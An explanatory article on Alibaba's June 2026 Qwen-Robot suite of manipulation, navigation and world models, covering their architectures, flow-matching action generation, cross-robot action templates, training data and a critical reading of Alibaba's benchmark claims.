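# Qwen-Robot: Alibaba's 2026 suite of AI models for robots

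## What did Alibaba release in June 2026?

On 16 June 2026, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba launched Qwen-Robot, a suite of three AI models for robots. Qwen is Alibaba's family of general-purpose AI models, which handle text, images and speech. The suite extends that family to embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body. Qwen-RobotManip controls robot arms ("manip" is short for manipulation, the robotics term for handling objects). Qwen-RobotNav steers mobile robots. Qwen-RobotWorld generates video of what would happen if a robot carried out an instruction.

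The suite's technical reports carry the Qwen team's name. Alibaba had set up a small robotics group within that team by October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba's Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025). Chen's *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* (2026) credits the suite to Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's AI research unit, and reports that some cloud customers were already piloting it. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

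In its launch statement, available as Mid-East.Info's *Entering the Physical AI Era*, Alibaba claims that the three models achieve "industry-leading performance across dozens of authoritative robotics benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the claim can be tested, but the Qwen team ran many of the evaluations itself. In RoboChallenge, an outside evaluation on physical robots, Qwen-RobotManip ranked first, completing the whole task in 45% of attempts, according to Alibaba Cloud's post *Qwen-RobotManip*.

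"Leading" can also mean either first overall or first among open-source models. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) lists Qwen-RobotWorld first overall on two of four benchmarks. On another, WorldModelBench, it came third overall and first among open-source models.

### Why a model that can describe a cup may fail to pick it up

*Alibaba Unveils Qwen's First Suite of AI Models for Robots* (Jungco, 2026) quotes the Qwen team's announcement: "Seeing is not acting." The seeing is done by a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen, it can output "The red cup is to the left of the kettle."

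To lift the cup, a robot has to move its end-effector (the gripper or hand at the end of the arm) to a particular point in space, at a particular angle, with its fingers a particular distance apart. For a simple two-fingered gripper, that takes seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the opening. The robot's controller needs a new set many times a second until the cup is in the air. The description "to the left of the kettle" doesn't specify any of these numbers. An error of two centimetres that would be harmless in a caption can make the robot knock the cup over.

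In principle, a model could learn to produce motor commands much as it learned to write captions, from a very large number of examples, but nobody has that many. The web has vast numbers of pictures paired with text but hardly any paired with motor commands, so someone has to produce robot data on purpose, with a robot, a room and usually an operator. DROID, one of the public collections the Qwen team used, contributed about 95,000 recordings totaling 500 hours, or roughly 19 seconds each.

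The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes manipulation data as expensive to collect and narrow in diversity. In *RoboTwin*, a benchmark for two-armed robots, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work outside Alibaba, also say that the scarcity of varied, high-quality demonstrations severely limits their field. Variety matters as much as quantity because a model trained mostly on recordings from a few laboratory tables can learn features of those tables along with the task, and its performance can drop sharply elsewhere.

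Robots also have different bodies, which roboticists call embodiments, each with its own arms, joints, sensors and cameras. A list of joint angles from a single seven-jointed arm is of little direct use to a two-armed robot of another make. The Qwen team found that its training datasets used different joint-angle conventions even for the same robot model, so the same visible motion can appear in the data as different numbers. Under those conditions, the team argues, adding data from more robots "produces interference rather than synergy".

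A robot's errors also accumulate, because each movement changes what its cameras see next, whereas a captioning model is finished once it has written the caption. If the gripper closes slightly off-centre and tilts the cup, the next image shows a tilted cup, which few training examples contain, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Even if each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step job would succeed about 60% of the time and a twenty-step job about 36%.

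In one of Alibaba's own tests, a robot running Qwen-RobotManip had to place three pieces of fruit. In ten attempts, it placed the first piece nine times, the second five times and the third three times. Alibaba Cloud reports an average success rate of 56.7%, which is the mean over the three stages, but at most three of the ten attempts (30%) can have completed the whole task.

### How robots learn from demonstrations

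Robot data usually comes from teleoperation. A person steers the robot from a distance, for instance with a handheld controller or by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Each recording also gets a written instruction, such as "fold the towel".

During training, the model receives the images, joint positions and instruction from one moment in one of these recordings and predicts what the operator did next. The training procedure compares the prediction with the operator's actual movement and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. By repeating this process, the model learns to grasp objects without anyone writing rules for grasping. Many models, including Qwen-RobotManip, predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in one step. A model that turns camera images and an instruction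 into robot movements is called a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

Because robot data is so scarce, developers seldom train a model from scratch. They add their own parts to a large pretrained model, called the backbone. The backbone has already learned what things look like and what they are called, so developers need the robot recordings mainly to train the link from seeing to moving. A model that trains only on movements can lose some of its general understanding of images and language, so the Qwen team kept ordinary vision-language examples in the training of both Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav.

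Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data from one setting, such as a customer's own robot and workbench. It can require little data by AI standards. In the trial that included the fruit task, Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip and two competing models on 130 teleoperated demonstrations across five tasks, an average of 26 per task.

Zero-shot performance is performance without any training examples of the task, place or robot being tested. A test can be zero-shot in one of these respects but not in another. In a further Alibaba experiment, a single model trained on 6,000 demonstrations from one type of robot, the CobotMagic, and 130 from another, the ARX. It was then tested on the ARX with four tasks for which it had no ARX demonstrations. The training data included both the robot and the tasks, but not together. A robot absent from the training data would be a much harder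 test, so the meaning of a zero-shot score depends on what the developers held back.

### What goes into each model, and what comes out

All three Qwen-Robot models use a Qwen vision-language model, but which one they use and how they use it vary. The table gives sizes in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model | Inputs | Output | Qwen component | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | One or more camera views, an instruction, the current state of the robot's joints and gripper | A chunk of arm and gripper movements | Qwen3.5-4B as backbone | 4 billion in the backbone, plus a ten-block action module |
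| Qwen-RobotNav | Present and past images from one or more cameras, an instruction | Eight waypoints | Qwen3-VL as backbone | Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | An image of the present scene, an instruction | Video of the predicted result | Qwen2.5-VL as encoder of the instruction | 7 billion in the encoder, 20 billion in the video generator, 127 million in the part that compresses and restores video frames |

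Qwen-RobotManip is the suite's vision-language-action (VLA) model. Its backbone interprets the images and the instruction, and its action module converts the result into movements. Because these movements depend closely on the hardware, differences between robot bodies cause more problems for this model than for the others in the suite.

Qwen-RobotNav performs vision-language navigation (VLN), which means moving through a space guided by instructions and camera images. It outputs eight waypoints, which are positions and headings for the robot to reach in turn. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) defines each waypoint as two coordinates on the ground and an angle. A small four-layer network computes the resulting 24 numbers from the backbone's final internal state. The waypoints don't specify how wheels or legs should move, so the robot's own control software has to work out how to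 travel along the path.

This abstraction helps explain how one model can follow instructions, travel to a goal, track a target and drive a car, the four jobs that TechNode lists. To switch from an indoor robot to a car, the Qwen team keeps the same architecture and changes the opening text of the prompt, which specifies the kind of machine the model is controlling.

Qwen-RobotWorld is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action. The Qwen team writes this as a function, s<sub>t+1</sub> = f(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), where s<sub>t</sub> is the state at time t, a<sub>t</sub> is the action and s<sub>t+1</sub> is the next state. The states are video frames, and the action is a sentence rather than the joint angles or steering commands used in many earlier systems. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-RobotWorld* gives the example "pick up the red cup and place it on the shelf",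 which implies a series of movements and an end state without mentioning any robot's joints.

The Qwen component also plays a smaller part here than in the other two models. Qwen2.5-VL encodes the instruction, and training leaves its parameters unchanged. A separate, much larger network generates the video, which can't control a robot's motors directly. The Qwen team says the model could make synthetic training data, provide a virtual place to test robot controllers, and guide a robot's plans. It calls these "promising application directions" and notes that they depend on task-specific adaptation.

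Gasgoo's *Alibaba Launches Qwen-Robot Series Embodied AI Large Models* (2026) describes the suite as "hands, feet, and brain". "Hands" and "feet" fairly describe Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav, but "brain" is misleading if it suggests that Qwen-RobotWorld decides what the robot should do. In the system that the Qwen team built around Qwen-RobotNav, the planner is Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model from outside the suite. It splits a large goal into smaller ones and calls Qwen-RobotNav for each stretch of travel.

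### One errand, three models

Suppose someone asks a household robot with wheels, cameras and two arms to find a mug in another room and put it in a drawer. This example illustrates how the models could divide the work, but Alibaba has not reported a demonstration of it.

A planner would first break the request into steps: search for the mug, pick it up, go to the drawer, open it, put the mug inside, close it. It would then call Qwen-RobotNav in its object-search mode to find the mug. Qwen-RobotNav would take in the camera images and return eight waypoints. The robot would move, and Qwen-RobotNav would use new images to produce new waypoints. It would need to keep using much of the earlier footage, or the robot might search the same room twice.

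Once the mug is within reach, the planner would hand over to Qwen-RobotManip with an instruction such as "pick up the mug". The model would produce one action chunk after another, with fresh camera images in between, until the gripper held the mug. Qwen-RobotNav would then bring the robot to the drawer, and Qwen-RobotManip would open it with the free arm, set the mug down inside and push the drawer shut. (A robot with one arm would have to put the mug down first, which is the sort of thing a planner has to notice.)

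Before the arm moves, Qwen-RobotWorld could take an image of the drawer and the sentence "put the mug in the drawer" and generate a video of the likely result, which other software might check for a collision. Or it could have generated videos of mugs and drawers months earlier to train the arm controller. The errand could also go ahead without Qwen-RobotWorld, since users can deploy the three models separately or together, according to 李's article *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

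The handovers between models would be a weak point. Qwen-RobotNav might register the mug as found but stop half a metre too far away for the arm to reach it. This could happen even if each model scored highly on its own benchmarks.

Alibaba's reported demonstrations cover parts of such an errand. 李 describes a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, that is asked to find a suitcase its owner has misplaced. The robot patrols, examines what it sees and finds the suitcase, but it does not have to pick anything up. In a similar case from the launch statement, a planner and Qwen-RobotNav check whether someone left a green umbrella at a coffee shop and report back. For the part of the errand that involves handling objects, Qwen-RobotManip put a block in a drawer in five out of five attempts, under conditions that resembled its training. Its main baseline, π0.5, which the US company Physical Intelligence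 released in 2025, failed all five.

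## How does Qwen-RobotManip control different robot arms with one model?

Qwen-RobotManip uses one pretrained network to control different robot arms. Each number going into or out of the network has to mean the same thing on every arm, so the Qwen team put much of its effort into how to represent movements. It uses the same 80-slot template for every robot and, where possible, expresses movements from a camera's point of view. The network also receives a short description of the robot and, in one version, a record of what the robot has just done.

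### From camera images to a chunk of movement

Suppose a robot receives the instruction "pick up the red cup". The backbone, Qwen3.5-4B, converts the camera images into visual tokens, or units of image information, and places them in one sequence with the words of the instruction. Its layers update each token using information from other tokens, so the token for "cup" can include information about where a cup appears in the image. The last layer outputs each token as a list of 2,560 numbers.

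Qwen-RobotManip passes those numbers to its action module, whereas a chatbot would use them to choose its next word. The module is a diffusion transformer, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them into a usable output. It is small next to the backbone, with ten blocks and 768 numbers per token. It works on its own sequence, which holds the current state of the joints and gripper followed by a draft of the coming movements.

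In each block, the tokens in this sequence first exchange information with one another, which lets a robot's two arms coordinate. They then get information from the backbone's output through cross-attention. The network computes a query for each movement token and compares it with a key from every backbone token available to that movement token. The better the match, the more information the movement token receives from that backbone token. The blocks alternate between image and text, so the position of the cup can shape the draft in one block and the wording of the instruction can shape it in the next.

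The model outputs action chunks that are all the same length. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* lists this fixed length and the model's response time as limits on tasks that need reactions in under a second. For example, if the cup starts to roll, it may be out of reach before the next chunk arrives.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) call this pairing of a backbone with a separate action module a dual-system design in *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*. In the main alternative, used by Google's RT-2 and the open-source OpenVLA, the backbone generates movements itself, one token at a time, as it would words. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy*, judge such models too slow for real-time control. A separate action module can instead work on all the numbers in a chunk at once.

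The Qwen team tried three ways of connecting the backbone to the action module. It pretrained each version on robot data alone and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes the scenes, camera angles and wording of an older test. Cross-attention to the backbone's last layer scored 87.5%. Two designs that copied the backbone's image and text tokens into the action module scored 87.0% and 86.4%. These differences are too small to show which design is most accurate, but cross-attention needed the least computation.

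### How flow matching turns noise into movement

Demonstrations often contain more than one good way to do a task. If half the operators steered around a bottle to the left and half to the right, a model that learned the average would steer into the bottle. The action module uses a method called flow matching, which can learn both routes and pick one.

During training, the procedure takes a real action chunk, a, from a recording and draws a chunk of random noise, ε, of the same size. It also picks a number t between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

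x<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t)ε + t·a

The blend goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the operator's actual movement at t = 1. The model receives the blend, t, the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and predicts the velocity a − ε, which is the direction and distance from the noise to the actual movement. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and a − ε.

The team draws t from a distribution that favours low values, so about 65% of the blends contain more noise than movement. It also pairs each recorded chunk with eight separate draws of noise and t. The backbone never receives the noise, so it needs to process the images only once for all eight draws.

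When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to blend in. The model starts from noise and predicts a velocity, moves a quarter of the way along it, predicts again from the new position, and so on for four steps:

x<sub>new</sub> = x<sub>old</sub> + ¼ × predicted velocity

This is Euler's method, a standard way of following a path in short, straight steps. Designers can choose how many steps to use. *ContextFlow* (2026), another flow-matching system for robots, uses ten.

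The team rescales its data so that nearly all values lie between −1 and 1. For example, if +1 stands for 5 cm to the right and the operator moved the gripper 4 cm to the right, then a = 0.8. With noise ε = −0.4, the velocity target is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. At t = 0.25 the blend is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the model should still predict 1.2. In use, a model that started at −0.4 and predicted perfectly would go to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8.

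In that example, a single full step would have reached the same place. The model needs several steps when there is more than one good movement. Suppose half the demonstrations have a = 0.8 (right of the bottle), half have a = −0.8 (left of it), and the model starts from noise of 0.4. The starting noise is unrelated to either route, so even an ideally trained model first predicts a velocity that points at the average, 0. One full step would end there, and the arm would hit the bottle. With four steps, the value goes from 0.4 to 0.30, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.79. As the share of noise shrinks, a positive value becomes stronger evidence for the right-hand route, and the last step moves almost all the way to 0.8. Starting from −0.4, the same model would end at −0.79 and the arm would pass on the left.

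### One template for every arm

The chunk also has to use a format that suits every robot. If each robot's numbers are simply listed in order, the same position can mean different things on different robots. Chen and colleagues point out that in π0, the predecessor of π0.5, the seventh number is the width of the gripper on an arm with six joints but the angle of a wrist joint on an arm with seven. Training one model on both arms therefore gives it conflicting training data about what the seventh number does.

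Some developers avoid the mismatch by giving each type of robot its own output layer, but *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (Xie, Meng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this doesn't resolve it. A fixed template instead assigns each quantity a permanent place. The idea predates Qwen-RobotManip. *MV-WAM* (2026) uses a 128-slot vector from RDT-1B, an earlier model for two-armed robots.

Qwen-RobotManip's template has 80 slots. Each of two arms gets a block of 29, and the remaining 22 are reserved for things such as the speed of a wheeled base. The table shows how many slots each of two common robots uses for its state. The Franka Panda is a single arm with seven joints. ALOHA has two arms, with six joints each in the AgileX version that the team uses.

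| Part of the template | Slots | Franka Panda | AgileX ALOHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arm: joint positions | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| First arm: position and orientation of the end-effector | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| First arm: gripper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First arm: joints of a multi-fingered hand | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Second arm: the same four groups | 29 | 0 | 16 |
| Reserve | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 17 | 32 |

The end-effector takes nine numbers here because the template uses six to describe orientation. Three would be enough in principle, but descriptions with three numbers have sudden jumps, like a compass reading that goes from 359 degrees to 0, which are hard for a network to learn. For actions, the model predicts the change in orientation, which is usually small, so three numbers are enough.

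The template includes both joint and end-effector values, which partly overlap, so users can run a robot in two ways. In joint control, the model outputs target positions for the joints. In end-effector control, it outputs a change in the gripper's position and orientation, and separate software calculates the joint movements needed to produce it.

The empty slots contain zeros. If they counted in training, every Franka recording would train the model to output zero for the second arm, and every ALOHA recording would train it otherwise. The team therefore attaches a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which slots are real for each robot. Training multiplies the error in each slot by its mask value, so errors in absent joints do not affect the model.

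It then divides the total error by the number of valid slots. Without this division, an ALOHA recording would count for nearly twice as much as a Franka recording only because it has more numbers. The team uses the same mechanism to drop faulty stretches of a recording. If one step in a chunk is invalid, the mask also removes all later steps in that chunk.

### The same visible motion, the same numbers

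Each slot in the template, such as slot 8, always holds the same kind of quantity. But the same value can describe different movements on different robots, because roboticists usually define the position axes relative to the robot's base.

Suppose two robots are at a table, each facing a camera placed at the same angle. Robot A's base has its x-axis pointing to the right of the image and its y-axis pointing away from the camera. Robot B's base is turned by 90 degrees, so its x-axis points away from the camera and its y-axis points left. Both robots push a cup 10 cm to the right. In base coordinates, robot A's movement is (10, 0, 0) and robot B's is (0, −10, 0). The two videos look alike, but the coordinates differ. If a model averaged the two movements, it would output (5, −5, 0), and robot A would push the cup diagonally towards the camera.

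The Qwen team converts the robots' movements into camera-frame delta poses, which are changes in the end-effector's position and orientation along the camera's axes. If the camera's x-axis points to the right of the image, both robots' movements become (10, 0, 0). Without this conversion, a large enough model could learn to recognise each robot and apply the right convention, but it would have to do so for every robot and every way of mounting it.

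To control robot B, the software reverses the conversion, so the model doesn't need information about how the base is turned. The software turns the model's (10, 0, 0) back into (0, −10, 0) and adds that to the gripper's current position.

In general form, let R be the rotation that converts the gripper's own axes into the camera's. If Δp is the displacement and ΔQ the change in orientation, both measured along the gripper's axes, the model learns to predict:

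Δp<sub>camera</sub> = R·Δp

ΔQ<sub>camera</sub> = R·ΔQ·R<sup>−1</sup>

The second line converts from camera axes to gripper axes, applies the turn, and converts back. Both formulas come from a paper whose first author, Anzhe Chen, is also a core contributor to Qwen-RobotManip.

The Qwen team also considered a more compact formula, which it credits to *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025). Its advantage is that it works whether a dataset records the gripper's position at the fingertips or at the plate where the gripper attaches to the arm. But it measures the gripper's rotation as though the gripper were swinging around the camera. If a gripper one metre away turns by 10 degrees on the spot, the compact formula can produce a displacement of about 17 cm. Any error in the camera's recorded position grows in the same way. Chen and colleagues note that the distance to the camera is usually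 greater than the movement, so the error can overwhelm the movement. The Qwen team chose the longer formula and corrected its data to account for the datasets' different reference points.

A robot usually has several cameras, and the numbers that describe a movement depend on which camera's axes are used. For single-arm recordings, the team picks an external or wrist-mounted camera at random during training. For two-armed robots, either both arms use one shared view or each arm uses the camera on its own wrist. The action module therefore needs information about how the cameras are placed relative to one another. The team builds the cameras' positions and angles into the module's cross-attention. This encoding depends only on the difference between two cameras, so the choice of a common origin for the room has no effect.

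### What the camera has to be calibrated for

This requires calibrated cameras, both in training and on the working robot. The software needs each camera's extrinsics (its position and orientation relative to the robot) and intrinsics (lens and sensor properties, such as the field of view). The formulas above depend only on the camera's angle. If the calibrated angle is off by five degrees, a 10 cm movement ends nearly 9 mm from where it should. The next chunk may correct some of that using new images, but 9 mm is enough to miss a small handle. An external camera needs recalibration whenever it is bumped or moved.

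Training data is a bigger problem because most existing robot datasets don't include extrinsics, according to Xie and colleagues. Their group, which includes several members of the Qwen team, built a tool called CalibAll to recover extrinsics from old recordings. It tracks a point on the gripper through a video and compares its path in the image with the path calculated from the joint angles, which gives a rough camera position. It then adjusts that estimate until a computer-drawn outline of the robot lines up with the robot in the image. On a test set of about 57,000 images of a Franka arm, the average error was 8 mm, compared with 14 mm for the best earlier method. The group applied the tool to about 97,000 recordings, but people had to step in when the tracking failed or the outline was wrong.

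Qwen-RobotManip can handle recordings and robots without calibration. A yes-or-no signal indicates whether camera data is available, and if it isn't, the model predicts movements relative to the robot's base. The model can also use joint control, as it did when it took first place in RoboChallenge. That result therefore isn't evidence that camera-frame commands work on physical robots.

The better evidence for the camera-frame representation comes from an experiment in which Qwen-RobotManip had to transfer skills from the CobotMagic to the ARX. Removing the representation cut the average success rate from 55% to 12.5%. *H-VLA* (2026) later used the same idea, expressing movements as changes along the axes of an external camera. No choice of axes can remove the physical differences between arms. A short arm can't reach as far as a long one, and two arms may need very different joint movements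 to put a gripper in the same place.

### Describing the robot in the prompt

Some of those differences can go into the prompt. Qwen-RobotManip's prompt is a short form with five fields for the instruction, the robot's name, the length of the task in time steps, the number of frames per second, and whether the camera is on the robot's side of the table or the opposite side. In the team's example, an ALOHA robot has to move a toy from the table to a mat, and the task lasts 1,000 steps at 30 frames per second, or about 33 seconds.

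The two timing entries matter because a model predicts movement per step. An arm moving at 30 cm per second covers 1 cm per frame at 30 frames per second and 2 cm at 15. Without the frame rate, the same motion would again appear as different numbers. The team calls the length entry "speed", although a higher value means a slower performance.

A user may not know all these values, so to prepare the model for incomplete forms, training randomly leaves out the robot's name, the length and the frame rate 15% of the time.

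### Adapting to what the robot has just done

A prompt stays the same throughout a task. It can name an arm but can't show that this particular arm lags behind its commands or that its gripper closes slowly. Qwen-RobotManip-Context also receives a record of the robot's recent behaviour from the same attempt. Each entry contains the camera images at one moment, the state of the joints and gripper, and the action chunk the robot then executed.

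The older images go into the backbone ahead of the current one. Two small networks convert the joint states and past movements into tokens, which go at the end of the backbone's input. The backbone can then relate the robot's actions to the camera images. None of the model's parameters change. The team borrows the term "in-context" from language models, which can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without further training.

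Such a model can go wrong by learning to copy the most recent chunk. Robots move smoothly, so the next chunk usually resembles the last one. If training always supplied the most recent chunk, the model could predict well by copying it, and training would do little to teach it anything else. On a real robot, copying fails when the motion has to change, such as when the gripper reaches the cup and has to stop and close.

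To prevent this, the team takes the record from a random point in the training episode. A chunk from 20 seconds earlier is useless as a guess at the next movement, but it still shows how fast this robot moves and how it grasps. When the model controls a working robot, it receives the most recent chunks instead. The team reports that without random sampling the model had a low training error but did poorly at the tasks, though it gives no figures for that comparison.

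It does give figures for the prompt and the record. They come from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development, which had trained on less data. For RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, a simulated test, the team fine-tunes the model on tabletop scenes with a white background, standard lighting and no clutter. The easy setting keeps those conditions, and the hard setting changes the background, lighting, clutter and table height all at once. All versions used joint control. "Steps" are the flow-matching steps from noise to movement.

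| What the model receives about the robot | Steps | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 71.2 | 54.2 | 62.7 |
| A learned code for the type of robot | 4 | 70.2 | 52.1 | 61.2 |
| A description in ordinary language | 4 | 71.7 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| The structured prompt | 4 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| The structured prompt and one past chunk | 4 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 63.3 |
| The structured prompt and one past chunk | 10 | 80.1 | 61.6 | 70.9 |
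| The structured prompt and one past chunk | 20 | 79.8 | 62.1 | 71.0 |

With four steps, adding the record lowered the average from 65.9% to 63.3% and made the robot's motion jittery. With ten steps, the jitter went away and the average rose to 70.9%. Twenty steps brought almost no further improvement. According to the team, the record makes the range of possible movements more complicated, so four steps no longer trace the path from noise to movement accurately enough.

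This can happen in the bottle example when the noise is 0.05, very close to the midpoint between the two routes. Four steps from there end at 0.24, which is neither left nor right of the bottle, while ten steps end at 0.80. Extra steps take more time, but only the small action module repeats its work, because the backbone's output stays the same.

The five-point gain over the structured prompt probably can't be credited to the record alone, since the two versions also differ in the number of steps. The team says that four steps were enough for smooth motion without the record, but it didn't report a score for the structured prompt alone at ten. The test changed the scenes but used the same robot as in training, so it doesn't directly test the team's view that the record works as an "implicit embodiment identifier", meaning that the model can infer from it what kind of body it is controlling.

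Results from the full-scale model are mixed as well. The version with the record did better on LIBERO-Plus (91.4% against 89.0%) and on the hard setting of RoboTwin-Clean2Rand (69.4% against 62.6%, under joint control). Part of the LIBERO-Plus gain came from trials in which the arm started in an unfamiliar position, where the score rose from 75.5% to 83.9%. This fits the idea that recent movements help the model work out how the arm behaves. But the version with the record did slightly worse on two other simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa365 (33.8% against 35.9%) and EBench (43.6% against 45.6%), and no better on a test of following unfamiliar instructions.

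The record causes another problem on physical robots, where the team observed that the model is slow to start moving. Nothing has happened yet at the start of a task, so the record contains only zeros. It therefore resembles the record of a robot that has been standing still, and such a robot tends to stay still. For this reason, the team keeps the plain version for users who care more about a quick start than about adaptation during the task.

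## What was Qwen-RobotManip trained on, and did more data help?

Because Qwen-RobotManip uses one action format for every arm, it can train on recordings from many robots at once. The Qwen team assembled about 38,100 hours of manipulation data for pretraining, the large first round of training before any fine-tuning. About 65% of those hours are videos of people in which software has replaced their hands with computer-drawn robot arms.

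| Type of data | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robots with one arm | 3,808 | 10% |
| Robots with two arms | 6,744 | 18% |
| Mobile and humanoid robots | 868 | 2% |
| Human video | 1,933 | 5% |
| Human video converted into robot data | 24,808 | 65% |

The robot data comes from nine public collections. The largest, InternData-A1, contributes over 3,600 hours, all from simulation, so recordings of physical robots make up at most about 7,800 hours, or a fifth of the corpus. AgiBotWorld-Beta adds about 2,400 hours from a two-armed humanoid.

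The human video is egocentric, meaning it was filmed from roughly the person's own point of view. EgoVerse supplies 954 hours, EgoDex 732 and VITRA 247. For EgoDex, people wore Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracked their hands while they did tabletop tasks. VITRA uses ordinary footage of cooking, cleaning and other activities, so software had to estimate the hand positions afterwards.

The converted data reuses this footage once for each of 15 types of robot arm. A video of one person folding a towel can become 15 videos of different robots folding the same towel in the same room. Without these repeats, the corpus has about 13,400 hours of distinct activity.

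### Turning a hand into a gripper

A hand has five fingers, while the grippers in the converted data have two jaws. The conversion software starts from 21 points on the hand in each video frame. It treats the thumb as one jaw and a "virtual finger", a blend of the index and middle fingertips, as the other:

k<sub>virtual</sub> = 0.7 k<sub>index</sub> + 0.3 k<sub>middle</sub>

p = ½ (k<sub>thumb</sub> + k<sub>virtual</sub>)

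w = ‖k<sub>thumb</sub> − k<sub>virtual</sub>‖

Each k is the position of a fingertip, p is the centre of the gripper and w is the width of its opening. Suppose the index fingertip is 6 cm from the thumb and the middle fingertip is 7 cm from it in the same direction. The virtual finger is then 6.3 cm from the thumb, so the gripper opens to 6.3 cm and its centre is halfway between the two.

The gripper also needs an orientation, which the software describes with three perpendicular axes. If d is the direction from the wrist to the virtual fingertip, the axes are:

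z = s (k<sub>thumb</sub> − k<sub>virtual</sub>) / w

y = (z × d) / ‖z × d‖

x = y × z

The z-axis runs from jaw to jaw, the y-axis is perpendicular to the plane of the hand's grip, and the x-axis is the direction the gripper approaches an object. The sign s is +1 for a right hand and −1 for a left hand, so both hands produce the same kind of gripper pose.

These formulas fail when the thumb and fingers touch, because w approaches zero and the direction from jaw to jaw becomes undefined. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the Qwen team and several universities, keeps the last valid orientation whenever the opening is under 1 cm. The software also smooths the path over time, since hand positions estimated frame by frame tend to jitter.

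This conversion loses any skill that depends on separate fingers. If someone rolls a screw between their fingertips, the robot version shows only two jaws that hardly move.

### Putting a robot in the picture

The images also have to change. One model, SAM 3, marks the person's arms in each frame, and another, ProPainter, replaces them with a plausible background.

The software then needs somewhere to put the robot. The video gives a path for the gripper but no position for the robot's base, and a badly placed arm could not reach the whole path. The software tries a grid of base positions. For each one, it takes a set of key frames, K, and uses inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put a gripper in a given pose. It chooses the base pose T that works for the largest share of key frames:

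T* = argmax<sub>T</sub> (1/|K|) Σ<sub>k∈K</sub> 1[IK(T<sup>−1</sup>T<sub>k</sub>) is feasible]

Here T<sub>k</sub> is the gripper pose in frame k, and the bracket is 1 if the arm can reach that pose and 0 if it can't. A base from which the arm can reach the pose in 18 of 20 key frames scores 0.9. The search runs again for each type of robot, because a short arm may not reach the poses that a long arm can reach from the same base. Wang and colleagues describe a version whose grid has 245 positions and 45 orientations, or 11,025 candidates per arm. Their score also favours bases from which the arm works at about 65% of its maximum reach, which leaves it some room to move.

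Once the base is in place, the software calculates the joint angles for every frame and draws the arms from the original camera's viewpoint. It estimates the distance to everything in the scene so that a mug in front of the gripper hides part of it.

People also move faster than teleoperated robots. To match the speeds, the team lowers the frame rate to 60% of the original for EgoDex, 45% for EgoVerse and 25% for VITRA, which slows the movements by factors of about 1.7, 2.2 and 4. If a hand leaves the camera's view, the team excludes that arm from training from then on.

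The result is a video of two robot arms with matching movement data, but the conversion doesn't simulate the grip. The mug rises because a person lifted it, even if a real gripper in that position would have dropped it. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* lists errors in the hand-to-gripper conversion and flaws in the filled-in background as limits on this data's quality. Wang and colleagues kept 18,561 hours from almost the same footage, a quarter less than the Qwen team had kept two months earlier. One of their checks used a vision-language model to compare each converted video with its instruction.

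### Removing bad recordings

Recordings of physical robots have their own faults. One of the team's filters checks whether the robot's movements match its commands. Since a command should come before the movement it causes, the software first finds, for each joint, the time shift that best lines up the commands with the measured positions. It then calculates how often the two change in the same direction. The team drops the recording if that fraction is below a threshold, typically 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for two unrelated signals.

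In the RoboMIND collection, 81% of the recordings from Universal Robots (UR) arms failed this test. That figure doesn't apply to the whole collection, since the original *RoboMIND* (2024) release has 107,000 demonstrations on four types of robot, one of them a UR5e arm. The Qwen team names unsynchronised clocks and lost data packets as general causes of such mismatches. The videos may look fine, but a model trained on them would learn to pair images with commands from the wrong moment.

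Other filters remove sudden jumps and extreme values. In the simulated InternData-A1, jumps came only from collisions, such as a gripper hitting a rigid object, and the team discarded the whole recordings. The team repaired other faults. For example, it calculated the gripper's position from the joint angles and compared the result with the recorded position. A constant difference usually meant that the dataset measured from a different point on the gripper, which the team could correct.

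The team also checked that the recorded joint positions matched the robot in the video and that the instruction matched what the robot did. When a vision-language model detected a mismatch or gave an uncertain result, the team used votes from several other models to decide whether to keep the clip.

It isn't clear how much the filtering improved the model, since the team reports no comparison with unfiltered pretraining data. The team turned the filters off for fine-tuning to keep every demonstration.

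### Is the training data really open?

The Qwen team says it built the corpus "without any proprietary data collection". TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Qwen robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI* (2026) reported this as training on "fully open-source data". The claim is true of the 38,100 hours of manipulation data, but pretraining also used about 28 million vision-language samples, some of them proprietary. The team doesn't say how many.

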